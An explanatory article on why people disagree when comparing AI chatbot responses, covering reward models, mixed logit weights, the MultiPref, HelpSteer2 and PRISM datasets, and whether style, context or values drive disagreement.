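# Do users disagree about AI responses because of style, context or values? The evidence

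## When is a disagreement about style, context or values?

Companies train AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgement. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give more responses like it. But people often pick different responses. They may disagree about style, if one of them dislikes bullet points, about context, if they need different things from the answer, or about values, if they hold different convictions about its subject. A reader may also have no firm preference and would pick the other response next week.

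How a developer should respond depends on whether users disagree because of style, context or values. If they prefer different lengths, a length setting is enough. If their situations differ, the chatbot may need to ask a question before answering. Differences in values are harder to handle, because a chatbot that adapts to them tells each person what they already believe, and someone has to decide whether that is a good idea. If a user's choice changes from week to week, there is no stable preference to adapt to. The usual data don't distinguish these cases, because they record which response a user chose but not why.

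### From choices to a score

Researchers call these records preference data. Developers collect them because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Their running example comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). When prompted for the name of the South African president, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred the second response, presumably because it was right, but it was also longer and more cautious. The stored comparison (a prompt, two responses and a mark for the winner) would look the same if the participant had cared only about the caution.

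*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that illustrate the main ways of collecting preferences. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and mark whether the one they prefer is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between the two scores.

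A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward r, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to people's choices. Liu and colleagues note that only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

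The formula contains no term for who is choosing. Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose A, which fits a score gap of about 1.39. It could be that 80 people would always choose A and 20 would always choose B, or that all 100 are alike and each would choose A four times out of five. Only the first population has a real disagreement, but a pooled model (one reward model fitted to everyone's choices together) produces the same gap for both.

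Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, generalised this problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is, what situation they are in and random noise in their judgement. This is much broader than "context" as defined below. They proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a pooled model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each would win. Borda count ignores how much each person gains or loses. In their hypothetical case, a college-admissions chatbot collects feedback mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if 80% of users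 lose 1 point of usefulness when a response mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the mention adds 1.2 points on average. But the response that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

Real reward models behave this way. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each held-out pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and nearly as large, at 1.34, where annotators had significantly preferred opposite responses. This is partly because developers commonly take a majority vote before training, and the original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with high disagreement. But training on every individual annotation did not fix the problem.

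One common fix gives each annotator a reliability number β, which multiplies the score gap inside the logistic function. Liu and colleagues say a larger β means the annotator's choices follow the common ranking more closely. That is reasonable if annotators differ in care or expertise, but if they differ in what they want, β makes someone with consistent minority preferences look careless.

### One choice, four explanations

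Style covers a response's length, format, tone and technical level, but not its substance. Context means facts about the user's task, knowledge or situation that change which response serves them. Values are convictions about what is good, right or permissible, on which people can differ even when they share the same facts and situation. This last condition distinguishes values from context. For example, two parents who disagree about alcohol only because they live under different laws differ in context, not values.

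Papers draw the lines between style, context and values in different places. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines values and style, defines values as moral and cultural beliefs and style as characteristics of communication such as verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. It has no separate category for context. Zhang and colleagues treat a preference as one about style when it rests on taste and hardly on content, but they also class technical complexity as style while attributing disagreements over it to users' "different backgrounds and goals", which is context by the definition above. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) says that some people want a concise definition and others a detailed one with examples, and calls these legitimate differences in what helps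 "a given person in a given context". That is fair, but a lasting taste for concise answers and a temporary need for one are different things for a model to learn.

Some of the confusion arises because style is a property of the response, while context and values belong to the reader and their situation. A reader's choice of the shorter response does not show why they wanted a short one.

People can prefer the same response because of context, style or values, and their recorded choices will be identical. For example, three people might compare two responses to a question with some moral content, such as whether a 15-year-old may drink a glass of wine at a family dinner. One response is short and permissive, and the other is long and cautious, with paragraphs on health risks and the law. All three prefer the short one. The first person's reason is context, because guests are arriving in ten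 minutes and they want an answer now. The second person's reason is style, because they always like brief answers. The third person's reason is values, because they would happily read a long answer but think that the parents should decide and that a chatbot should respect their decision.

A fourth person might make the same choice for no lasting reason. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators' scores for two responses sometimes conflicted with how they ranked them. They explained their rankings by pointing to differences between the responses (one was "a bit unnatural"), but explained their scores mostly by describing what was good about each. So the way a question is asked can change which response people appear to prefer. In the extreme case, the answer is a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no view and answers only because they were asked.

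### Shared, personal and occasion weights

A simple model makes the wine example precise. Describe each response by its features, such as how short it is or how permissive, and write x_k(a) for the amount of feature k in response a. Then the rating that person i gives response a on occasion t is

rating = sum over features k of (w_k + d_ik + o_ikt) × x_k(a) + error

Here w_k is the shared weight, the average weight people in the population give feature k. The personal deviation d_ik is how far person i's usual weight differs from that average, and o_ikt is how far their weight on occasion t differs from their usual weight. A person chooses the response with the higher rating.

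Economists and transport researchers have used mixed logit models like these for decades. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies them to language models, lists earlier uses from travel choices to health care. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019) set out the version with all three weights in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, then for given weights the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the gap between their ratings before error. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the person and the occasion included. Krueger and colleagues add that the standard practice is to let tastes vary between people but hold them fixed within each person. Some psychologists think instead that people construct preferences at the moment of choice, which the occasion term allows for.

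Now some invented numbers. Let the shared weight be 1 for brevity and 0 for permissiveness. The person in a hurry has an occasion deviation of +2 on brevity. The person who likes short answers has a personal deviation of +2 on brevity. The person who defers to parents has a personal deviation of +2 on permissiveness. In the original comparison the short response has both features and the long one has neither, so each person's gap is 3. Even the probabilities match. They come apart only in further comparisons:

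| Chance of choosing the short response | Short permissive or long cautious | Short cautious or long permissive | The second comparison again, with time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| Likes brevity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Thinks it is the parents' decision | 95% | 27% | 27% |

Swapping the features distinguishes the third person from the other two, but distinguishing the first from the second requires observing them on another occasion. In general, variation within a person can be distinguished from variation between people only when each person is observed several times, as Aboutaleb et al. (2020) explain in *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models*.

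Many personalised reward models omit the occasion term. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's weights as a population term plus a per-user term, which is that user's deviation from the population term. Setting every per-user term to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so comparing the two versions measures what the per-user terms add. A conventional reward model has a single set of weights, and inspecting them can't separate what everybody wants from what only some people want.

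The model also separates a shared bias from a disagreement. Suppose response A uses a list and a warm tone, and response B uses neither. Every reader gives lists a weight of 3. Warmth has a shared weight of 0, but one reader deviates by +1 and another by −1. The first reader therefore rates A above B by 4 points, and the second by 2. Lists account for all of the average gap of 3, and warmth accounts for all of the 2-point difference between the readers. Ignoring error, both readers choose A, so their choices don't show the disagreement. If both responses used a list, the gaps would be +1 and −1, and the readers would choose opposite responses. A feature that everyone rewards equally can therefore explain most of the ratings while hiding a disagreement about another feature.

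Annotators can favor one side of a stylistic choice overall and still disagree about it individually. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) fitted a shared weight and annotator-specific weights to features of Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. Using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists was the least preferred feature overall and by far the most divisive. Its weights had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature, and an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Annotators also tend to prefer longer responses overall, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

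If two responses contain equal amounts of a feature, a person's choice between them doesn't show how much that person cares about the feature. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the features on which a dataset's response pairs differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. PRISM's designers told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from confounding the results, so we can learn little from PRISM about a taste for long answers. Similarly, if every response in a dataset took the same moral stance, people's choices would show no disagreement about values, even if those people disagreed bitterly.

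However, the three weights don't correspond exactly to style, context and values. Low income lasts from one conversation to the next, so a student's need for information about the Pell Grant would appear as a personal deviation, just as a taste or conviction would. A steady personal weight on permissive answers might belong to someone with firm views on parental authority, or to someone who has a teenager at home and keeps asking about it. The model can distinguish stable weights from unstable ones, and one feature from another, but identifying the reason for a weight takes additional evidence.

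### Where style and values meet

Some features of a response are hard to classify even before anyone asks why users disagree about them. A feature is probably style if a writer could change it without changing what the response asserts, permits or withholds. Turning a list into paragraphs easily meets this test.

A refusal differs from an answer in more than style because it withholds the substance, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly classify refusals separately from style. People also react to refusals in opposite ways. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered the predicted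 win rate by 14 points. Among people who vote against a refusal, a politer one would satisfy those who object only to being lectured (style), but not those who think adults are entitled to an answer (values) or a novelist with a harmless purpose (context).

Hedging is harder to classify. Ghate and colleagues count confidence as a dimension of style, and removing a "perhaps" may change only the tone, but it can also turn a guess into a claim. In HH-RLHF, annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. In PRISM, where many conversations concern contested subjects, annotators disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked it even more when a model declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic. A taste for confident prose seems unlikely to explain that whole pattern. Some readers of an answer about abortion probably care whether a chatbot ought to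 take sides, which is a question of values, even though a style benchmark would label the feature they are reacting to "confidence".

Disagreements about tone towards religion are also hard to classify as style or values. Neutral discussion of religion raised the predicted win rate in PRISM by 9 points. One reader may see a neutral tone as ordinary good manners, while a devout reader may find that it treats revealed truth as one opinion among several. If so, the tone itself expresses a position on religion, and changing it would also change the substance for at least one of them.

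## What reasons appear when disagreements are examined one by one?

The most direct way to learn why people disagree about two responses is to read both and look for differences that could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Until then, public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair or one merged label, so outsiders couldn't see the disagreements. With help from the datasets' creators, they released each annotator's individual judgements.

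### Finding and labelling the disagreements

Both datasets draw mainly on requests that real people typed into chatbots. MultiPref's 189 annotators were hired through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and judged an average of about 225 examples each. HelpSteer2's annotators were roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and averaged about 75 each. Annotators within each dataset didn't agree much. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

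Zhang and colleagues called a pair of responses diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had a significant preference, which in HelpSteer2 means a gap of two points or more. About 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's fit this definition. It is fairly loose, since three strong votes for A and one slight vote for B are enough. Fewer than half of the diverging pairs in the held-out test sets (74 of 178 in MultiPref and 69 of 147 in HelpSteer2) had significant preferences on both sides.

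The team drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and used them to draw up a list of causes. Three authors then labelled 50 fresh pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of labels was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a more lenient measure here because it gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. These scores are respectable for this kind of judgement, but they also mean that the people who wrote the list quite often gave different reasons for the same disagreement.

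| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
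| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One pair can carry several labels, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%, or about 1.6 labels per pair. The refusal rows probably overlap. Safety and capabilities appear to be grounds for refusing, while the other two rows depend on how many of the responses refused, so a single refusal could fall under one row of each kind. The share of diverging pairs with any refusal label is therefore between 20% and 45% in MultiPref, and between 4% and 8% in HelpSteer2.

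Most of the examples are everyday requests. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53 (verbosity). Two accounts of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot differed in whether they used numbered lists or headings (format). Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" differed mostly in how good the nonsense was (aesthetic taste). When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one response described itself as a robust database and the other printed a command prompt, ready for input. The user could have meant either, so the team labelled the task underspecified.

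The percentages are rough. Nearly all are even numbers, which suggests that they come from samples of 50 pairs. If so, the true share for verbosity in MultiPref, reported as 38%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, and the difference from HelpSteer2's 44% could be due to chance. The difference in safety refusals (eight pairs against none) is too large for chance to explain.

### Does style explain most disagreement?

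According to the abstract of the published paper, most disagreements are "due to factors such as task underspecification or response style". The wording in the body is that such factors "influenced" more than 75% of them, which is safer because the labels don't show which difference decided the vote. A pair labelled for both verbosity and an error counts towards the 75%, even if every annotator who rejected the longer response did so because it was wrong.

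The method also favours style as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement from the prompts and responses, without asking the annotators. A researcher can see that one response has 356 words and another has 53, but can't see what the annotators believe. Any two responses differ somewhat in length or layout, so a style label is nearly always available, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

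The taxonomy also has no category for values. If two annotators disagreed about an answer on euthanasia because only one of them thinks it is wrong, the researchers would have had to file the pair under style, refusals or something else. Some of the refusal examples look like this. In one, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other lists some ways. Annotators who disagree about whether it is wrong to hit an animal would split over these responses, and the label would be "safety". In another, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. The first response says that Latinos, like all people, can be both privileged and oppressed, and the second says that they are not privileged. The team classed both responses as refusals, but they make different claims about a political subject. Zhang and colleagues connect the refusal results to earlier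 research in which judgements of offensive language and social acceptability varied with people's background and identity.

Context has slightly more support, because underspecified tasks and complexity both count as context under the definitions used here. But the annotators in these datasets were judging responses to other people's requests. If two of them disagree about the PostgreSQL prompt, they are making different guesses about what the person who wrote it wanted, which that person presumably knew. The 20% and 22% are therefore evidence that prompts leave out information that matters to the choice, which later experiments test by supplying it. They are only weak evidence about how often real users' situations differ.

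There is no category for a non-attitude either, where an annotator had no real preference and just clicked on something. The "errors" class covers only mistakes in the responses that annotators missed or weighed differently. Zhang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the assumption that disagreement is noise. They do establish that people had sensible grounds for disagreeing in most pairs, but not that people disagreed on those grounds. If an annotator votes at random between two necklace answers, any resulting disagreement will look exactly like one about verbosity.

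*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how annotators read as well as what they prefer, because preferences alone make it hard to tell differing opinions from low confidence or careless work. Annotators who re-read text tended to agree with each other, while longer and looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a response was not, which is some evidence that disagreement doesn't come from people skipping the text. A looping path, however, could mean that the annotator was torn or was comparing closely. Carelessness may not be confined to a few people either. In another dataset, PluriHarms, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied by degree across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones.

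*Beyond the Binary* proposes a simpler scheme, in which users would disagree if the prompt allows several correct answers or if the two responses are paraphrases of each other. A researcher can check both conditions from the text alone, without guessing at the annotators' motives. But the first condition groups together requests for poems, ambiguous instructions and moral questions, which a developer would want to tell apart. People with firm convictions would also deny that a moral question has several correct answers.

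Still, the claim about style is believable for the kind of request that fills these datasets. People's values seem unlikely to make them disagree about a response on hot pot, for example. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond such requests.

### How the prompts change the answer

The reasons for disagreement differ between MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, safety refusals account for 16% of the diverging pairs, and pairs in which both responses refuse account for 20%. Both figures are zero in HelpSteer2. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's Harmless data, the part of HH-RLHF in which people deliberately raised harmful subjects. A dataset without prompts that models refuse can't contain disagreements about refusals, even if its annotators have strong views on them.

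The mix of prompts in a dataset can greatly change the share of disagreements that values explain. As an invented example, values might explain 2% of disagreements about everyday requests and 60% of those about contested moral and political questions. If 5% of the disagreements in a dataset concern contested questions, values explain about 5% of the total (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%). If half of them do, the figure is 31%, even though the users and their convictions are the same. A finding that most disagreement is about style therefore applies to users in general only if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask. Even then, it would describe the bulk of conversations rather than the ones where disagreement matters most.

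A third sample in Zhang and colleagues' paper supports the same point. They used one of their reward models, described below, to predict which prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, were most divisive, and read the top 50, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of them (42%), some models complied and others refused, compared with 4% or 5% of the diverging pairs in the original datasets. Another 8 (16%) were underspecified. The top three were requests for a description of a person in a photograph, a sexualised fight scene between two video-game characters, and the solution to an integral in an image.

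These 50 prompts are an extreme group by design, because the model counted a response as divisive if it predicted that annotators would give it the lowest or the highest score. A refusal might get both. Someone who finds a list slightly irritating probably takes off one point. If that is right, style disagreements are more common but milder, and a count of disagreements gives them more weight than users would. Refusals also don't always involve values. In the integral example, one model worked on the problem and another said that it couldn't view images.

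### Reasons in the annotators' own words

Researchers can ask annotators for their reasons instead of guessing. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English.

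These justifications can't be compared directly with the taxonomy's percentages, because they explain every choice, including the unanimous ones. Suppose three annotators judge each of 100 pairs of responses. In 50 pairs, one response contains a plain mistake, and all three reject it and write that it is incorrect. In the other 50, both responses are correct, and the annotators split two to one over length. Half of all justifications would then mention correctness, even though none of the disagreements were about it. In the earlier model, correctness would have a large shared weight but almost no personal deviations.

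The material also differs, because Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts and responses with profanity, harmful or illegal content, bias or stereotypes, which removes many occasions for disagreement about values. For each pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other. They dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, on the view that the task was "overly subjective" or that someone had missed something important. After this, kappa is 0.89, which they attribute partly to stricter hiring and quality control and partly to this filtering. The filtering makes sense if the aim is a clean training signal, but it removes most of the evidence needed to study disagreement.

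Written reasons are also limited evidence, because annotators may repeat what their guidelines call important. Those judging code, for example, were told to check whether it had enough comments. A reason like "too long" also doesn't explain why the length bothered the reader, since all three people in the wine example could write it. A useful follow-up would collect reasons from both sides, on diverging pairs only, and ask each person what would have changed their mind.

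### Teaching a reward model to expect disagreement

Standard reward models can't recognise which pairs annotators will disagree about, though this should be possible if disagreements have sensible causes. The earlier HelpSteer2 results showed this failure, and Zhang and colleagues found it in MultiPref too. Their Bradley-Terry model, trained on majority votes, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 80% on diverging pairs.

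Their alternative is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In the mean-variance version, the reward for response A follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The difference between the rewards for two responses then has

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that people tend to judge similar responses similarly. During training, the team set ρ according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They then cut the curve into the labels that annotators can give. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Training pushes the areas under the curve towards the actual proportions of annotators who gave each label.

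Two pairs of responses can both have a mean reward difference of 0 but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for the first pair, the curve implies that 68% of annotators will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 1.5 for the second, only 26% will call it a tie, and 16% will significantly prefer each response. A single-number reward model gives both pairs a gap of 0, so it can't distinguish the real dispute over the second pair from the first pair, which needs no attention.

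The team used AUROC to measure how well each model could distinguish significantly diverging pairs from high-agreement ones. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Held-out accuracy, MultiPref | Held-out accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
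|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Earlier mean-variance method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| New mean-variance method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Classifier over the five scores | not applicable | 0.648 | not applicable | 65.9% |

The best distributional models improve on the standard ones by about 0.16, and the new mean-variance method doesn't reduce accuracy. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and is much less accurate. The best model's score of 0.648 is still not high, since it means that, given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the model ranks them the wrong way round about 35% of the time. That is good enough to list prompts for a person to check, as the team did with WildBench,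 but not to decide automatically which users need different answers.

Developers often use language models instead of human annotators to compare chatbots, and these judges have the same problem as standard reward models. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74% of pairs) as when they largely agreed (73%). It also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When one response complied and the other refused, it chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. A chatbot designed to ask in such cases will therefore score lower, even if half of its users would have welcomed the question.

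A distributional model still doesn't show why people disagree. A large variance could come from two responses that differ in length or from two that take opposite sides on abortion, and a length setting would help only with the first. Like a pooled model with a single score, a distributional model also can't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one.

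## What did people in the PRISM study reward, and where did they differ?

Unlike the annotators behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, often about subjects they expected people to disagree about, and each rated responses in several conversations. Beforehand, they also told the researchers what they wanted from an AI. PRISM therefore offers a better chance of finding disagreements about values and of checking whether a person's preferences carry over from one conversation to the next.

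### How PRISM worked

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. They matched the UK and US samples, of 300 people each, to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited the rest through 33 smaller national studies, with quotas to keep the world's regions roughly balanced. The whole sample still leans White, Western and educated.

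In an initial survey, participants described their values and their ideal AI in a few sentences each. They also stated their priorities by using sliders from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that an AI should be factual, safe, creative and so on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged close to 90. "Reflects my values or cultural perspectives" averaged only 54, with answers spread across the whole scale. So people disagree about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, and someone with firm convictions may not want a chatbot to repeat them.

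Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the chatbots. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything they liked (unguided), two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two alternative responses at each later turn. Afterwards, participants rated how well the top-rated opening response had done on the attributes from the survey and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. They also wrote open feedback. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

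Model responses often exceeded the requested length of about 50 words, with a mean of 89 words and a median of 71. Length therefore varied more than the designers intended, but participants were mostly choosing between a short paragraph and a longer one, and hardly ever had to compare a paragraph with a full page.

### Topics, regions and favourite models

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by topic, and about 70% fell into one of 22 groups. People who had chosen a controversial conversation asked more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. Older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region. But conversation type and demographics together explained only about 3% of the variation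 in whether a prompt fell under a given topic, averaged over the topics.

The team then ranked the models by how often they beat one another. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Rankings also changed with region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Meta's smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

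These regional shifts are weak evidence of different values. People in different regions asked about different topics, and a model may answer questions on some topics better than others. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked more about aliens and GPT-4 answered those questions poorly, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. They balanced the conversation types to reduce this problem, but not the topics within each type. Chance also matters, because the ten best models were hard to tell apart in random samples of 100 people.

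The PRISM study also found that no single model would satisfy most people. In the US sample, the most popular model won 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, well above the 25% expected by chance with three rivals, but most people who saw it still preferred another model.

In 40 cases, different participants typed the same prompt and received the same response. Their highest and lowest ratings of that response were 35.4 points apart on average. When one person rated two identical responses, the average difference was 5.8 points. Comparing the two figures is unfair, and gives weaker evidence of real disagreement than it appears to, because the identical responses that one person rated nearly always appeared on the same screen. The 5.8 points therefore measure how consistently people position a slider, not whether they would give the same rating a week later.

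The 35.4 points also include several kinds of disagreement. Three people asked whether God exists, got the answer "yes", and rated it 71, 17 and 17. The low ratings could have come from atheists, or from believers who expected more than one word. Eight people typed "hello", received the same polite offer of help, and rated it from 21 to 100. Differences in values are unlikely to explain that range. Some people probably use the top of the slider for any acceptable response, while others reserve it for impressive ones.

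### Which features raised ratings?

Comparing responses within a conversation removes differences in how people use the top and bottom of the slider. In a simpler regression by Kirk and colleagues, longer responses and lists raised ratings, and refusals lowered them. That regression left out the participant and the prompt, and it explained less than 6% of the variation. They also reported that when at least one model refused, participants chose a response without a refusal 73% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that participants disliked refusals, because if one response in four is a refusal, a person choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time.

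Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 opening responses from all 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response by computer. Seven were attempts to capture the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted phrases such as "consult a doctor" for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The other five were features that the survey had left out: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusal language, which includes disclaimers like "as an AI". Their model is

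rating = conversation term + sum over features k of β_k × x_k + model term + position term + error

Here β_k is the shared weight of feature k, written w_k in the earlier model. The conversation term is a separate constant for each conversation. Suppose one person gives 90 to a long curry recipe and 80 to a short one, while another gives 40 to a long answer about abortion and 30 to a short one. The conversation terms account for the 50-point difference between the two people, which may come from how generously they score, the topic or both. That leaves the 10 points by which each person preferred the longer response. The model term adjusts for the average advantage of a better chatbot, and the position term adjusts for where the response appeared on the screen.

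Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length (measured within conversations) went with 5.56 more rating points. Similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, went with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusal language went with 2.14 fewer points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05), although participants had rated safety 80 out of 100 on average in the survey.

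The shared weights are small compared with the 52-point gap in ratings between the best and worst responses in a typical conversation. The model and position terms alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

Longer responses usually contain more information, so the weight on length isn't purely a matter of style. Participants saw longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The regression can't show whether they liked the additional information or took length as a sign of effort. It also can't show whether people would favor length among today's much longer responses, because a person who prefers 90 words to 45 may not prefer 900 to 450.

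Both responses in later turns came from the same model, so those turns are a useful check on the weights from the opening turn. The weights predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of these pairs, against 50% for guessing. Length still raised ratings, but by only 1.84 points.

The shared weights also depended on the conversation. Length counted for 1.68 points more in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and refusal language lowered scores by 1.18 points less. Perhaps people put up with "I don't have personal opinions" when they ask about abortion, but not when they ask for a recipe. Most participants appear to share this effect of context, so it wouldn't by itself make two people disagree about the same pair of responses.

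### How much did people differ?

To measure differences between people, Chen and colleagues let each feature's weight vary from person to person and between one person's conversations. This matches the personal and occasion deviations described earlier. They first divided each person's ratings by their usual spread, so that someone who uses a wide range of the slider doesn't appear to care more about everything. In these units, the shared weight on length is 0.23, so one unit equals about 24 rating points.

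| Feature | Shared weight, rating points | Personal spread | Occasion spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Refusal language | −2.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Each spread is a standard deviation. For length, the personal spread (0.17) is large compared with the shared weight (the mean, 0.23). If people's weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people usually prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. The same calculation suggests that about 15% dislike lists, close to the 18% of Community Alignment annotators who Movva and colleagues estimate prefer paragraphs. It also suggests that about a quarter of people don't mind refusal language or even like it.

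Relevance, by contrast, has a large shared weight that barely varies from person to person, so people seem to agree that a response should address the question. How much this matters does vary between conversations.

For most features, weights vary at least as much between one person's conversations as they do between people. Each conversation had a different prompt, so the variation within a person may not be fickleness. The same person might sensibly want a long answer about mortgages and a short one about which wine goes with fish. Differences between people may also reflect what they ask rather than their taste, because someone who always asks complicated questions will keep preferring longer answers. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by allowing the weight on length to depend on the length of the prompt and the type of conversation. The variation between people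 barely changed, so these two factors don't account for it, though other lasting differences in people's situations still could.

The evidence that participants differed in how much they rewarded length depends on the statistical model. When the researchers simulated participants with no lasting differences, the test statistic never exceeded 8, compared with 103 in the real data. But a second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out that participants didn't differ at all.

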